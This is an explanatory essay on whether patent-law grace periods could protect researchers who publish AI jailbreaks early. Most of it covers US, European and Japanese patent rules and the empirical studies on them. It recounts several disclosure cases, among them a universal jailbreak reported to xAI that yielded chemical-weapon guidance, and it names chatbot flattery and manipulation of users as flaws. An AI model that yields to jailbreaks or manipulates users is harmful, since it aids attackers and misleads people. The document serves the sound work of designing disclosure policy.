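# Patent-style grace periods as a way to protect researchers who publish AI weaknesses before a fix exists

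## What is a grace period, and what has it to do with AI weaknesses?

In patent law, a grace period is the time after an inventor's own publication during which the inventor can still file for a patent. Some patent systems have no grace period, or almost none. In those systems, an engineer who describes a new valve in a journal in March and applies for a patent in June can't get one, because the article has made the valve public and it no longer counts as new. With a one-year grace period, the article would not count against the application. The length and conditions vary by country. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists six months for Andorra and one year for Argentina.

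People who look for weaknesses in AI models face a choice like the engineer's. They can publish at once and lose something, or keep quiet while the public goes without the knowledge. Several groups have proposed better ways to report and publish such weaknesses, but no published proposal appears to apply the patent rule to AI weaknesses.

### A report without an answer

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, wrote to xAI, the developer of the Grok models, about a way around a model's safeguards that worked for many kinds of harmful request. The email contained screenshots, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. It went to the address that the company's own bounty program names for problems with its models. An automated message came back and nothing else, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026),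 in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. (Adam Gleave, the co-author, heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.)

A researcher in this position can stay silent, but then the weakness may remain open and neither the public nor the government hears of it. Posting the finding on X warns everyone and embarrasses the company into acting, but it also gives the method to anyone who wants to use it to get a weapon recipe before the fix arrives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post openly, though they say many finders do so anyway. Their own essay, which came ten months after the email, describes the report and the silence but leaves out the method.

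Other finders report similar experiences. David Kuszmar contacted OpenAI soon after finding a ChatGPT jailbreak known as "Time Bandit", and the company pointed to the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd. US authorities, including the FBI, showed no interest. A second attempt, made with the news site BleepingComputer, also failed. CERT, a body that coordinates reports of security flaws, finally got through after Kuszmar passed the matter to it, heise online reported in *ChatGPT*. Michael Fire and Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University warned the developers of several leading models about a jailbreak that affected them all. According to Futurism, the two researchers told the press that some developers never replied and others said jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programs.

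These are mostly the finders' own accounts, and three of them do not give a rate. A company might also fix a weakness without writing back. But the finder cannot know that, and has to decide what to do based on an automated reply.

### The vocabulary of disclosure

A weakness is any reproducible way in which an AI model or its safeguards fail. This includes failures that aren't security vulnerabilities in the ordinary sense, such as a chatbot flattering its users into bad decisions. "Jailbreak" is a narrower term for an input or series of inputs that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, such as a message that gets a chatbot to help with a cyberattack when it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak, like Barton-Cooper's, works across a wide range of harmful requests, including those about cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

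Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed date. It is the usual practice in software security, where researchers and vendors settled on it after a long dispute. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, applies the practice to AI models in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted in August 2026. It generally tells the developer first about universal jailbreaks and other severe security problems. It decides case by case how to disclose what it calls behavioral flaws, such as flattery or manipulation, partly because public knowledge of such a flaw may help people choose a safer product and be of little use to attackers.

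The waiting period, also called an embargo or a disclosure window, is the time the finder stays silent after the private report. Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days, unless the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the weakness and both sides agree to a longer wait.

A bounty is a payment from a developer to someone who reports a weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, run bounty programs for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

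A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects research from punishment if it meets stated conditions. A company might promise, for example, not to sue or ban anyone who tests its model in good faith and reports the results to it privately. Researchers want such promises because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. They also note that a safe harbor written for ordinary security research may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Transluce puts some pressure on developers to offer safe harbors by reserving the right to publish without advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy that includes one.

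### Three different grace periods

People in AI policy and software security already use the phrase "grace period", with meanings that have little to do with patents. One of those meanings is directly opposed to the patent one, so this section distinguishes them before going further.

In almost every country, the right to a patent belongs to whoever files first, and the patent office checks the application against the prior art, meaning everything already public or already filed that can defeat it. This normally includes the inventor's own articles. *Promoting Transparent Use of the Grace Period* (2015), a paper from Group B+, a group of mostly industrialized countries and their patent offices, defines the grace period as a time before filing within which certain disclosures do not damage the application. The paper lists several reasons for having one. Inventors who disclose an invention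 by accident can still seek a patent, the public sees new research earlier than it would if everyone waited for the application to appear, and small firms can test the market or look for investors before paying to file. The main objection is that the grace period creates uncertainty for outsiders, since a competitor who reads the inventor's article cannot tell whether the invention is free to use or a patent is on its way.

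In software security, a grace period is extra time for the vendor to fix a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws in software, gives a vendor 90 days from the private report to release a patch. If the vendor misses that deadline but can deliver within another 14 days, the team may grant an extension on request, which Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* calls a "grace period". Suppose the team reports a flaw on 1 March. The vendor has until 30 May, or 13 June with the extension, and the team publishes the details on 29 June, after users have had time to install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw against real people, the deadline is seven days instead of 90, and the extension is three days instead of 14.

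Both the ordinary 90 days and the extra 14 protect the vendor and its users. The finder gains nothing from this time and has to keep quiet until it ends. Silence also has a drawback for users, because they go on relying on a flawed product. Willis (2025) announced a Google trial to try to reduce this problem. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero publicly names the vendor and product and says when the deadline expires, but keeps the technical details private.

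Regulators use the phrase in a third way, for the time after a new rule when the authorities do not yet enforce it or businesses do not yet have to comply. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service, calls the time providers have to comply a "grace period" that ends on 2 December 2026. According to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Lewis Silkin, only systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had this time, and newer ones had to comply from that date. This kind of grace period protects businesses from a sudden change in the law. It does not concern the publication of discoveries, so it has no further bearing on the question.

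The patent and software meanings of "grace period" conflict, which is easy to miss until one tries to write a rule. Suppose a statute grants "a grace period of 90 days" for jailbreaks. A software engineer would take this to mean that the researcher must say nothing for 90 days while the developer works on a fix, and that the period ends with publication. A patent lawyer would take it to mean that the researcher may publish today, and that publication starts a 90-day period for claiming whatever it would otherwise have forfeited, perhaps a bounty or recognition as the first finder. Anyone who supports "a grace period for AI researchers" should therefore say whom the period is meant to protect. From here on, "grace period" has its patent meaning, and the time during which the finder stays silent is called the "waiting period".

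### The argument for borrowing the patent rule

The case for carrying the rule over is short:

1. Early publication of AI weaknesses is valuable.
2. It costs the publisher something, and the cost keeps some people from publishing.
3. Patent law removes a similar cost for inventors by means of the grace period.
4. So a similar rule could remove the cost for people who publish AI weaknesses.

Put like this it sounds reasonable, but every step can fail.

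Early publication helps users and governments judge how far they can trust a safeguard, and it may alert other developers whose models share the flaw. Keeping a weakness secret may also protect less than it seems to. Research by one of the two essayists, Barton-Cooper or Gleave, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public, which makes independent rediscovery of a weakness look quite likely. But attackers also read publications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Publishing most inventions poses no comparable danger, so the difference between a weakness and an invention already matters when weighing early publication.

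Much also depends on whether developers can fix the weakness at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, a waiting period makes people safer, and publishing before it ends forfeits that benefit. If Google is right, the weakness will often remain unfixed after a 90-day wait, and publishing on day 91 will do about as much harm as publishing on day 1. The relevant evidence is how long finders actually wait and what happens to the weakness in the meantime.

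Supporting the claim that publishing an AI weakness hurts the person who found it requires listing the losses and who imposes them. The finder might forfeit a bounty, lose access to the model, face a legal claim, or see someone else get paid for the same discovery. If many jailbreakers post on X anyway, these risks evidently don't deter everyone. They may mainly deter people with a job, a visa or a research contract to lose, but that is a guess until someone examines the cases. Where a law or a company's safe harbor already protects people who publish before a fix, there are no losses left for a new rule to prevent.

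Group B+ lists different kinds of reasons for patent grace periods. One is fairness to inventors who disclose their work by accident, and a grace period rescues them almost by definition. Another is that the public sees research earlier, which is a prediction about behavior. Inventors might publish when they would have anyway and just feel safer, or they might still hold back because they also want patents in countries with stricter rules. Patent statutes determine what an early discloser can recover and against whom, but only data on publication before and after a change in the law can show whether grace periods make people publish sooner, and who is worse off if they do.

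The last step, from patents to AI, seems the weakest. An inventor who publishes too early loses a patent because patent law requires novelty, so an exception in patent law can restore it. An AI researcher's losses depend on several parties. A company decides who may use its model and whom it pays, courts and legislatures decide what counts as unlawful access, and other researchers decide whom to credit. An exception made by one does not bind the others. A workable rule would need someone to grant the grace period, conditions that researchers can meet, and a way to handle dangerous details. For the xAI case, it would also have to specify what Barton-Cooper could have published, how soon after the automated reply, and what the company would have been barred from doing in response.

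## How does patent law protect an inventor who publishes before filing?

Under the American grace period, an inventor's own publication does not count against a patent application filed within a year. After that publication, what other people publish or file about the same invention mostly does not count either. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea also excuse the inventor's own publication, but a later publication by an independent rival can still defeat the application there. European patent law excuses almost no publication before filing.

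Someone who publishes an AI weakness early might want protection against a developer who penalizes them for publishing, say by refusing a bounty, or against a later filer who collects the bounty instead. The American patent statute gives inventors both kinds of protection.

### What counts against an application

The rule is in Section 102 of Title 35 (Patents) of the U.S. Code. Congress rewrote the section in 2011 and last amended it in 2012. An applicant gets a patent if nothing in the prior art prevents it and the invention meets some other requirements. Paragraph (a) defines prior art.

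Paragraph (a)(1) covers what the public could already know. This includes earlier patents on the invention, printed descriptions of it, its public use or sale, and anything else that let the public learn of it before the application's effective filing date. That date is normally the day the applicant files. If the applicant filed an earlier application for the same invention, at home or abroad, and properly claims its date, the earlier date counts. Neither the author nor the place matters, so the inventor's own talk in Seoul counts as much as a competitor's article in Chicago. Before the rewrite, a public use or sale counted only if it happened in the United States, according to the USPTO's *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), part of the US patent office's manual for examiners. (AIA stands for the America Invents Act, the 2011 law.)

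Paragraph (a)(2) covers patent applications by other people. These usually stay secret for about 18 months, so if a rival files in June, the application becomes public around the end of the following year. It then counts as prior art from the day the rival filed it. An inventor can therefore lose the right to a patent because of an application that nobody outside the patent office could have read at the time.

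An examiner can use prior art to reject a patent application on two grounds. If one earlier document describes every element of the invention, the invention is not new. If no single document does, the examiner can still combine several and find that the invention would have been obvious to a skilled person, so a document that describes only part of the invention can contribute to a rejection.

Under the older law, an inventor could often overcome a rival's publication by proving an earlier date of invention, for instance with a laboratory notebook. The 2011 law ended this for applications filed on or after 16 March 2013. An inventor who hasn't filed yet can now keep precedence over later rivals only by disclosing the invention publicly.

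### What the grace period removes

Paragraph (b) lists the exceptions. Under (b)(1)(A), a disclosure by the inventor does not count if it happened "1 year or less" before the effective filing date. The same goes for a disclosure by someone who got the information from the inventor, such as a journalist who reports on the inventor's talk.

Under (b)(1)(B), other people's disclosures in that year also do not count as prior art if the inventor had already publicly disclosed the same subject matter. This applies whether the other person copied the inventor or had the same idea independently.

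Paragraph (b)(2)(B) extends this to other people's patent applications. If the inventor publicly disclosed the invention before a rival filed, the rival's application does not count against the inventor. Under a separate exception, (b)(2)(A), it also does not count if the rival got the subject matter from the inventor, even in private.

The exceptions for rivals' applications have no one-year limit, but an inventor who relies on an earlier publication to remove a rival's application from the prior art still has to file within a year of that publication. After that, the publication becomes prior art, and no exception can remove it.

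### An example with dates

Suppose an engineer publishes a full description of a new valve on 1 March 2026. A rival who independently designed the same valve, and has published nothing, files for a patent on 1 June 2026. The engineer files on 1 February 2027.

In the United States, neither the engineer's article nor the rival's application prevents the engineer from getting a patent. The article appeared eleven months before the engineer filed, so (b)(1)(A) excludes it. The rival filed eight months before the engineer, which would normally defeat the engineer's application, but the engineer had made the valve public three months before the rival filed, so (b)(2)(B) excludes the rival's application too.

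The rival's application fails even though it was filed first, because the engineer's article appeared before 1 June 2026 and is therefore prior art against it. The rival can't use (b)(1)(A), because the article came from someone else, or (b)(1)(B), because the rival had published nothing before 1 March.

In Europe, the same article prevents both the engineer and the rival from patenting the valve, because the strict novelty rule applies no matter who wrote the article. Anyone may then make the valve.

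Small changes to the engineer's behavior change the result:

| What the engineer does | Who can get the US patent | Who can get the European patent |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes on 1 March 2026, files on 1 February 2027 | The engineer | Nobody |
| Publishes on 1 March 2026, files on 2 March 2027 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Publishes nothing, files on 1 February 2027 | The rival | The rival |

If the engineer publishes before the rival files, the rival can't get a patent in Europe or the United States, even if the engineer never files. The ordinary requirement of novelty blocks the rival, and the grace period only keeps the engineer's own application from being rejected for the same reason.

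That distinction applies rather well to AI weaknesses. A later filer can hardly claim to have been the first to find a jailbreak that has been on the internet for three months, so publication already blocks some later claims. Early disclosers still lack the exception, a rule that would let them publish first and remain eligible for the reward.

### How similar the rival's version must be

The example assumed that the rival designed exactly the same valve, but two people seldom describe an invention identically. According to the USPTO's *Prior Art Exceptions under AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(b)(1) and (2)* (2022), the exceptions remove from the prior art only what the inventor had already made public. Even an obvious variation on it still counts as prior art.

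Suppose the engineer's article describes a valve with elements A, B and C, and the rival's application describes A, B, C and D, where D is a new seal. Only D in the rival's application counts as prior art against the engineer, as of the rival's filing date. If the engineer has meanwhile thought of the same seal and claims it in the February application, the examiner can reject that claim. The rival can't patent the plain valve but may be able to patent the valve with the seal, if adding the seal wasn't obvious to someone who had read the article. An inventor who publishes early and keeps improving the invention therefore has some reason to file for the improvements quickly.

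If an inventor shows slides at a conference, a rival's later journal article on the same thing doesn't count as prior art against the inventor's patent, even though the wording and medium differ. The same is true of a later description that is more general than the inventor's, such as one of a metal valve when the inventor described a copper valve. The USPTO's *Prior Art Exception Under AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(b)(1)(B)* (2022) justifies this as fair, since otherwise someone who read the inventor's disclosure could block the patent by republishing it in more general terms.

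A general disclosure normally does not protect the engineer against a rival's later, more specific one. If the engineer described a metal valve and the rival then describes a copper one, the copper valve remains prior art. The exception is a general term that immediately brings every specific case to mind, as "halogen" does for a chemist. If the engineer described a copper valve and the rival then describes a steel one, the steel valve also remains prior art, because the engineer had not disclosed that alternative.

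Some people wanted a looser rule. The USPTO received about seventy comments on its plans for the new law in 2012, a number of them on this point, but kept its reading in its *Examination Guidelines for Implementing the First Inventor To File Provisions* (2013). The guidelines do not have the force of law, so a court could still interpret the statute more generously.

Inventors get more protection from publishing in detail. An inventor's article can remove a rival's disclosure of A, B and C from the prior art without explaining how to make them. But to defeat the rival's own application for lack of novelty, the article must describe every element, arranged as in the rival's claim, and a skilled person must be able to make the invention from it without undue experimentation. A short article that only lists A, B and C may therefore protect the inventor's application but fail to stop the rival's,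 although an examiner could still use it to argue that the rival's invention was obvious.

A researcher who announces a jailbreak without revealing the method, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave did in their essay, is in roughly this position. Under a rule as strict as the patent office's, the essay would protect them only for what it described, and someone who later published the specific method could claim it as new. Publishing a valve's full design is harmless, so this problem never arose in patent law.

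### Proving the earlier disclosure

An examiner who finds a rival's article usually can't know that the inventor gave a talk on the same invention months earlier, so the inventor has to show it, normally in a signed declaration. The USPTO's *Use of Affidavits or Declarations Under 37 CFR 1.130* (2022) illustrates the procedure with hypothetical cases, and the version the office last updated in March 2026 keeps the same rules.

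In one example, Maria presents an invention, X, at a virtual conference on 7 June 2020. Keiko publishes a journal article about X on 16 March 2021, and Maria's company applies for a patent on 18 May 2021. The examiner finds Keiko's article and rejects the application. Maria then signs a declaration giving the content and date of her talk, and the company's attorney attaches the slides. This evidence is enough, so the examiner should withdraw the rejection. If Keiko's article had also described a related invention, Y, the description of Y would remain prior art, and the examiner could argue that Y made X obvious.

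An applicant who relies on a printed publication must attach a copy. If the disclosure was not printed, the declaration must describe it in enough detail to show what became public. If the rival's application is still pending, the patent office can also use the copy when examining that application, because the inventor's publication may be prior art against it.

Inventors may also have to explain their own publications when other people are named on them. In another of the office's cases, Anwesha applies alone for a patent on an invention described in an earlier article that names Bob as a co-author. She declares that Bob was a graduate student who worked under her supervision and did not help conceive the invention. The office accepts this without a statement from Bob. In a similar case, the earlier disclosure is a patent application that names both Alexis and Mehdi. Alexis declares only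 that she made the invention, without explaining what Mehdi did, so the office maintains the rejection. No declaration is necessary if everyone named as an author on the article is also named as an inventor, or if the new patent application identifies the earlier disclosure as the inventor's.

If a rival's application claims the same invention, an inventor can't use a declaration to accuse the rival of taking it and has to petition for a separate proceeding before the patent office's appeal board. An inventor who published first doesn't need to make that accusation. In the valve example, the engineer has to prove only what the article contained and when it appeared, which is far easier than proving that the rival copied it. The same would be true of a researcher with a dated post about a jailbreak.

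### Why a private sale earns no protection

Inventors also reveal their work less publicly, such as by sending a sample to a buyer. In July 2024 the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, considered whether a private sale protects an inventor against a rival's later filing.

Mr. Liao invented the HyperDrive, a device that adds ports to a laptop. On 17 November 2016, he offered to sell it to the owner of a company called Sanho. Sanho received a sample and ordered 15,000 units on 6 December, and Liao's company accepted the order. On 13 December, someone else filed a patent application, known as Kuo after its named inventor, for a similar docking device. Liao's own application dates from 27 April 2017.

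A competitor, Kaijet, later challenged the patent on Liao's device. The patent office's board found the challenged claims obvious in light of several combinations of earlier documents, all of which included Kuo. Sanho replied that (b)(2)(B) removed Kuo from the prior art because the sale a week earlier had publicly disclosed the invention.

Sanho argued that a private sale should count in the inventor's favor because it can also count against the inventor who makes it. The Supreme Court had decided in 2019 that even a private sale puts an invention "on sale" under (a)(1).

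Judge Dyk (2024), writing for the court in *Sanho Corp. v. Kaijet Technology International Limited, Inc*, rejected the argument that an inventor's private sale publicly discloses the invention. Congress had written "disclosure" in one part of the section and "publicly disclosed" in another, so the word "publicly" had to add something. Dyk also relied on the purpose of the exception. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for making the invention public. The exception protects inventors who made their inventions public before filing, because it would be unfair to let someone else appropriate the invention by filing after that. Liao, the inventor, had told only one buyer, Sanho. They arranged the sale over WeChat, a messaging service, and the sample went by private courier. They had no confidentiality agreement, but there was no sign that anyone beyond Sanho had learned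 how the device worked.

The court didn't say how public a sale has to be. Sanho had also pointed to a Kickstarter fundraising campaign, but the board found that its photographs and articles either came after Kuo or lacked the necessary detail. Sanho raised the point too late on appeal.

After this decision, a private sale can only hurt the inventor. The inventor must file within one year of the sale or it becomes prior art, and the sale gives no protection against a rival.

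Dyk's reasoning is a problem for copying the rule to AI, because coordinated disclosure is private by design. A finder who reports a jailbreak only to the developer has, like Liao, told one other party. If someone else posts the same jailbreak during the waiting period, a rule copied from section 102 would not count the earlier private report. Finders would therefore have a reason to post at once. An adapted rule would have to count a private report to the developer as well, even though the public has not yet learned anything from it.

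### How other countries differ

The European Patent Office's *Substantive Patent Law Harmonisation* (2025) sets out a draft European position on what a grace period should look like and compares it with the law of five countries. All five allow 12 months. They differ on what the inventor has to declare, whose disclosures count, and what happens to people who start using the invention after reading about it:

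| | Must the inventor list earlier disclosures? | Does an independent rival's later publication count against the inventor? | Can someone who learned of the invention from the inventor's publication, and used it before the filing, continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No, if it discloses the same thing | No |
| Japan | Yes, within strict time limits | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes, at any time until grant | Yes | No |
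| Australia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | No | Yes | Only if they didn't know the applicant was the source |
| Draft European position | Yes, within strict time limits | Yes | Yes |

Competitors can learn from the Japanese and Korean declarations which publications the inventor wants excused. Under the draft European version, the applicant would have to claim the grace period when filing and supply the details within a month. An inventor who gave three talks but listed only two would lose protection for the third, which could then defeat the application. In Korea the inventor could still add the missing talk until the office grants the patent. Under American law the inventor would not lose protection by failing to list a talk, but a competitor who reads an American inventor's article has no list to check it against.

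The treatment of rivals matters more for someone deciding whether to publish. Suppose the rival in the valve example had published an article on 1 June 2026 instead of filing. In the United States, the article would not count against the engineer's application. In the other four countries, it would defeat the application, even though the engineer published first. The draft European position has no equivalent of (b)(2)(B) either, so if the rival independently filed an application in June, it would also defeat the engineer's once it became public. The engineer's article would in turn defeat the rival's application. An inventor who publishes under rules like these has to file quickly, before anyone else publishes or files.

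Australia is distinctive in how it treats prior users, people who were already using an invention before the inventor filed for a patent. If a factory owner there reads the engineer's article in March 2026 and is making the valve by July, the owner may be able to continue after the engineer gets the patent. This answers the objection that outsiders can't tell whether a published invention is free to use, but it leaves the engineer with a competitor whom the patent can't stop. The United States protects prior users only if they were using the invention commercially at least a year before the inventor filed or first disclosed it, whichever came earlier, so nobody who learned of it from that first disclosure can qualify.

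Countries also count the 12 months differently. The United States counts back from an earlier foreign application if the inventor properly claims its date. The other four count back from the filing in their own system. An engineer who publishes in March 2026, files in the United States in February 2027 and files separately in Japan in December 2027 would meet the American deadline but miss the Japanese one by nine months.

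Europe's existing exceptions are much narrower than any of these. *EPO announces consultation on grace periods and novelty*, a page from the patent attorney firm Murgitroyd, explains that they cover disclosures at internationally recognized exhibitions and disclosures that result from an evident abuse of the applicant. Theft of the information or a breach of confidence would be an abuse. Neither exception protects an engineer who chooses to publish in a journal.

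The draft position would change this, but it is not law and would not bind European governments even if their delegations approved it. More than seventy representatives of patent offices, businesses and other groups discussed the international rules in Munich in February 2026. The European Patent Office's *Global stakeholders meet at the EPO to discuss substantive patent law harmonisation* (2026) reported that they were still debating which date the grace period should run from and whether to require a declaration. For now, an inventor who wants a European patent as well as an American one has to file before publishing.

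## Do patent grace periods bring earlier publication, and at whose expense?

A grace period lets inventors publish before they file for a patent, but it may not make them publish any sooner. Suppose a chemist has a result ready for a conference in May, but the patent application will take until October to write. With a grace period, the chemist can present in May instead of waiting until October, so other chemists learn of the result five months earlier. But if the chemist would have presented in May anyway and given up on the patent, the grace period produces an extra patent and no earlier knowledge. And if the application is also ready in May, the chemist may delay filing until November so that the patent expires six months later. The public then learns of the result no sooner and waits longer to use the invention freely.

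Nagaoka and Nishimura (2015), in *Use of Grace Periods and Their Impact on Knowledge Flow*, set out these three possibilities and examined which best describes Japanese inventors. Their results, like most of the evidence, suggest that grace periods lead to earlier publication, at least among scientists. Competitors are worse off because they have to wait longer to learn whether a published idea is free to use.

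### Publication delays in the United States and Europe

In *The grace period in international patent law*, Franzoni and Scellato (2010) compared how soon academic inventors publish under American and European rules. They matched 299 American patents and 62 European ones with scientific articles on the same work. In 27.4% of the American cases the article came out before the application, so the inventor relied on the grace period. The other inventors filed first, although American law didn't require it.

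*The European patent system and the grace period* (2022), a study by the European Patent Office, found that articles appeared on average 2.8 months after filing for patents that stayed in the United States, 9.9 months after for American patents whose owners also applied abroad, and 16.2 months after for European patents. The 9.9-month figure is the most informative, because these inventors had a grace period at home but stood to lose their European rights by using it. However, people probably pay for foreign patents mainly on their more valuable inventions, which they might keep quiet for longer anyway.

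A short gap between filing and publication may mean that the article came out sooner or that the application went in later. Nagaoka and Nishimura point out that if a European files and publishes on the same day, and an American publishes that day but files a year later, the American appears to publish twelve months faster when the gap is measured from filing. The comparison also leaves out conference talks, which were long the main way Japanese academics disclosed inventions early.

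### Fifty years of Japanese records

Japan has better data, because applicants there must tell the patent office which earlier publication they want excused. Nagaoka and Nishimura studied roughly 77% of the domestic applications from 1992 to 2008, when the grace period was six months. Universities used the grace period for about 15% of their applications and companies for about 0.5%.

One test relied on a change in the international filing rules. From January 2004, a single international application automatically kept open the option of a patent in every member country for up to 30months. This gave inventors more to lose by publishing early, since doing so would rule out a European patent. The change shouldn't have affected people who publish without thinking about patents and rely on the grace period afterwards. Yet use of the grace period fell, most of all in fields where international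 applications were common. There was no such drop for inventions shown at exhibitions, which many countries don't count against a patent application.

So inventors seem to weigh the choice before they publish. They also used the grace period more for inventions that drew on many scientific papers, and less for applications with many claims, which are a rough sign of commercial value. This looks more like the behavior of scientists hurrying to publish first than of companies trying to prolong a patent.

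Nagaoka and Nishimura then checked whether the knowledge spread by comparing how often each invention was cited in other people's later patent applications and in the inventor's own. A good invention should be cited more in both, but an early talk should increase only citations by others, since the inventor already knows the content. On this measure, use of the grace period was associated with 6.3% more citations by others for company inventions and 4.0% more for academic ones.

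About half of the company figure comes from companies citing their own inventions less. Citations by others were 3.1% higher, and self-citations were 3.1% lower. Nagaoka and Nishimura suggest that these inventions often come from basic research, which the company itself follows up slowly. If so, self-citations are not a neutral baseline, and the effect on other people may be closer to 3% than 6%.

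Nagaoka (2024), in *Economic Analysis of the Grace Period*, extended the records to cover 1970 to 2020, when Japan loosened its rule three times. In 2000 it began excusing online publication and stopped requiring the application to describe exactly the same invention as the publication. In 2012 it began excusing every form of disclosure, including sales, and in 2018 it lengthened the period from six months to twelve. The share of applications using the grace period rose from about 0.4% in the 1990s to about 1.2%.

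After 2012 the growth came from exhibitions, promotion and sales, while scientific disclosures fell along with total applications. Scientific publications and news reports still led to more citations by other inventors, but Nagaoka found no evidence that sales and promotion did. More people used the broader rule, but it is not clear that it spread more knowledge.

The longer period also led universities to file later. Their median delay between publishing and filing rose significantly after 2018, and about a quarter of their applications arrived after most of the period had passed, both when it was six months and when it was twelve. But applications that used the grace period tended to cite recent work. An application held back for months would cite older work, so Nagaoka doubts that the grace period delays filing on average.

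Citations by other inventors are a reasonable measure of benefit when a publication describes a valve or a drug. If it describes a jailbreak, the people who use the idea would include attackers, so a 6% increase in uptake could be helpful or harmful depending on who they are. None of these studies measured harm from the published content. They can support the claim that people publish sooner when they lose less by doing so, but not that the public is better off when the publication is a working attack.

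### What strict novelty costs European inventors

The EPO studied what happens without a grace period. It interviewed 823 companies and 282 research institutions about their European patent filings from 2018 to 2020. Earlier surveys had mostly collected opinions, so the EPO asked mainly about what applicants had done.

European universities had to delay or cancel a publication for 12.1% of their patent applications, and publishing too early prevented another 7.8%. For large European companies, the figures were 2.3% and 0.8%. Small and medium-sized companies had to delay or cancel publications almost as often as universities, at 10.4%, but publishing too early prevented only 1% of their applications.

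The 12.1% is the most direct sign that strict novelty holds back research, but the delays seem to have done fairly little damage. Half of the universities that had delayed or cancelled a publication said the main consequence was a lost chance to enhance their scientific reputation, and about a third saw no significant consequence. Publishing too early was worse for them. In 71% of the cases in which it kept a university from filing for a patent, the university lost an opportunity to develop or sell the invention.

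The EPO estimates that strict novelty causes trouble in about 10,000 cases a year, or 6% of the European applications filed in 2021. In half of them the applicant had published too early to file, and in the other half had put off publishing. European research institutions account for only about 620 of the cases, although people usually argue for a grace period on behalf of universities. US applicants account for 5,260 and European companies for 3,870. Some American applicants declined to be interviewed because the grace period didn't interest them, so those who took part may have had more trouble than most.

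The 10,000 figure is a count of present difficulties. Actual use of a European grace period could be lower, because some inventors would still file first, as most of the American academics did, or higher, because others would relax their internal rules and publish things they now keep confidential.

### Who bears the uncertainty

A competitor reads the engineer's article of 1 March 2026 and wants to make the valve it describes. Under strict novelty, only an application the engineer filed before the article appeared could succeed. Such an application becomes public about 18 months after filing, so by September 2027 the competitor can be sure whether one exists. With a one-year grace period, the engineer can file as late as 1 March 2027, and that application may stay secret until September 2028. This lengthens the competitor's wait from 18 months to 30. Anyone who builds a factory in the meantime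 may have to close it or pay for a license.

In an earlier survey by the consultancy Europe Economics, more than 40% of respondents expected a grace period to raise the cost of legal opinions on whether a product can be sold without infringing a patent, and about 1% expected the cost to fall.

The EPO asked applicants how they would react to four versions of the rule: one without conditions, as in the United States, one with a declaration, as in Japan and South Korea, one with prior user rights, as in Australia, and one with both. The percentages below are shares of all European patent applications, so a company that files a thousand counts for more than one that files two:

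| Version of the rule | Filed by applicants who would use it occasionally or often | Filed by applicants who expect significant legal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 27.4% | 54.8% |
| Declaration | 16% | 36.6% |
| Prior user rights | 9.1% | 44.1% |
| Declaration and prior user rights | 9.6% | 38.2% |

The 27.4% is the share of applications filed by applicants who would use the grace period at least occasionally, not the share that would use it. If the grace period had no conditions, US companies would account for 44% of this potential use, while European companies would bear 65% of the expected uncertainty. The companies that benefit would therefore largely be different from those that bear the uncertainty, and based in different countries.

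Just having to declare earlier disclosures would deter many companies. With this requirement, the share of US companies expecting to make frequent use of the grace period falls from 30% to 2%. Research institutions, however, said they would use it more, which the EPO calls counterintuitive. Perhaps universities that publish openly can easily list their publications, while companies have to track every product launch and sales pitch.

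Prior user rights deter nearly everyone from using a grace period, including research institutions. About 60% of these institutions would use an unconditional grace period at least occasionally, but only 24% would use one with prior user rights. Conditions that protect outsiders therefore work partly by making early publication less attractive, which defeats some of the grace period's purpose.

Respondents expected more uncertainty with prior user rights than with a declaration, even though these rights exist to reassure outsiders. The EPO thinks this is because respondents answered as patent owners, who would worry about such rights, although it had asked them to imagine themselves as competitors. It did not interview competitors who file no European patents, so the actual burden on outsiders is unknown.

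Nagaoka argues that early publication can also reduce uncertainty. A competitor who hears about the valve in March can drop a duplicate project sooner. Japanese examiners also used inventions with a grace period more often, and sooner, as grounds for rejecting other people's applications. Nagaoka suggests publishing such applications soon after filing, which would remove much of the 18-month secrecy and most of the problem it causes the competitor.

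A grace period for AI weaknesses could create similar uncertainty. If researchers could claim a bounty months after posting a jailbreak, the developer and any later filer wouldn't know whether a claim was still coming. A short declaration at the time of posting would remove that uncertainty, and the survey gives some reason to think academic researchers wouldn't mind making one.

### The strictest country's rule

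An inventor who wants patents in several countries has to meet each country's rules, and China, like Europe, excuses only a few special kinds of disclosure. Franzoni and Scellato argued that the strictest law therefore tends to prevail. In the EPO survey, 53% of US companies had postponed or cancelled a disclosure in the previous three years to keep their European rights, even though the US has the world's most generous grace period.

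The effect also appears in Japan, but it is modest. Nagaoka estimates that growth in filings in Europe, China and the international system between 2004 and 2019 lowered the share of university applications using the grace period by 1.6 percentage points, about a tenth of the 2014 level.

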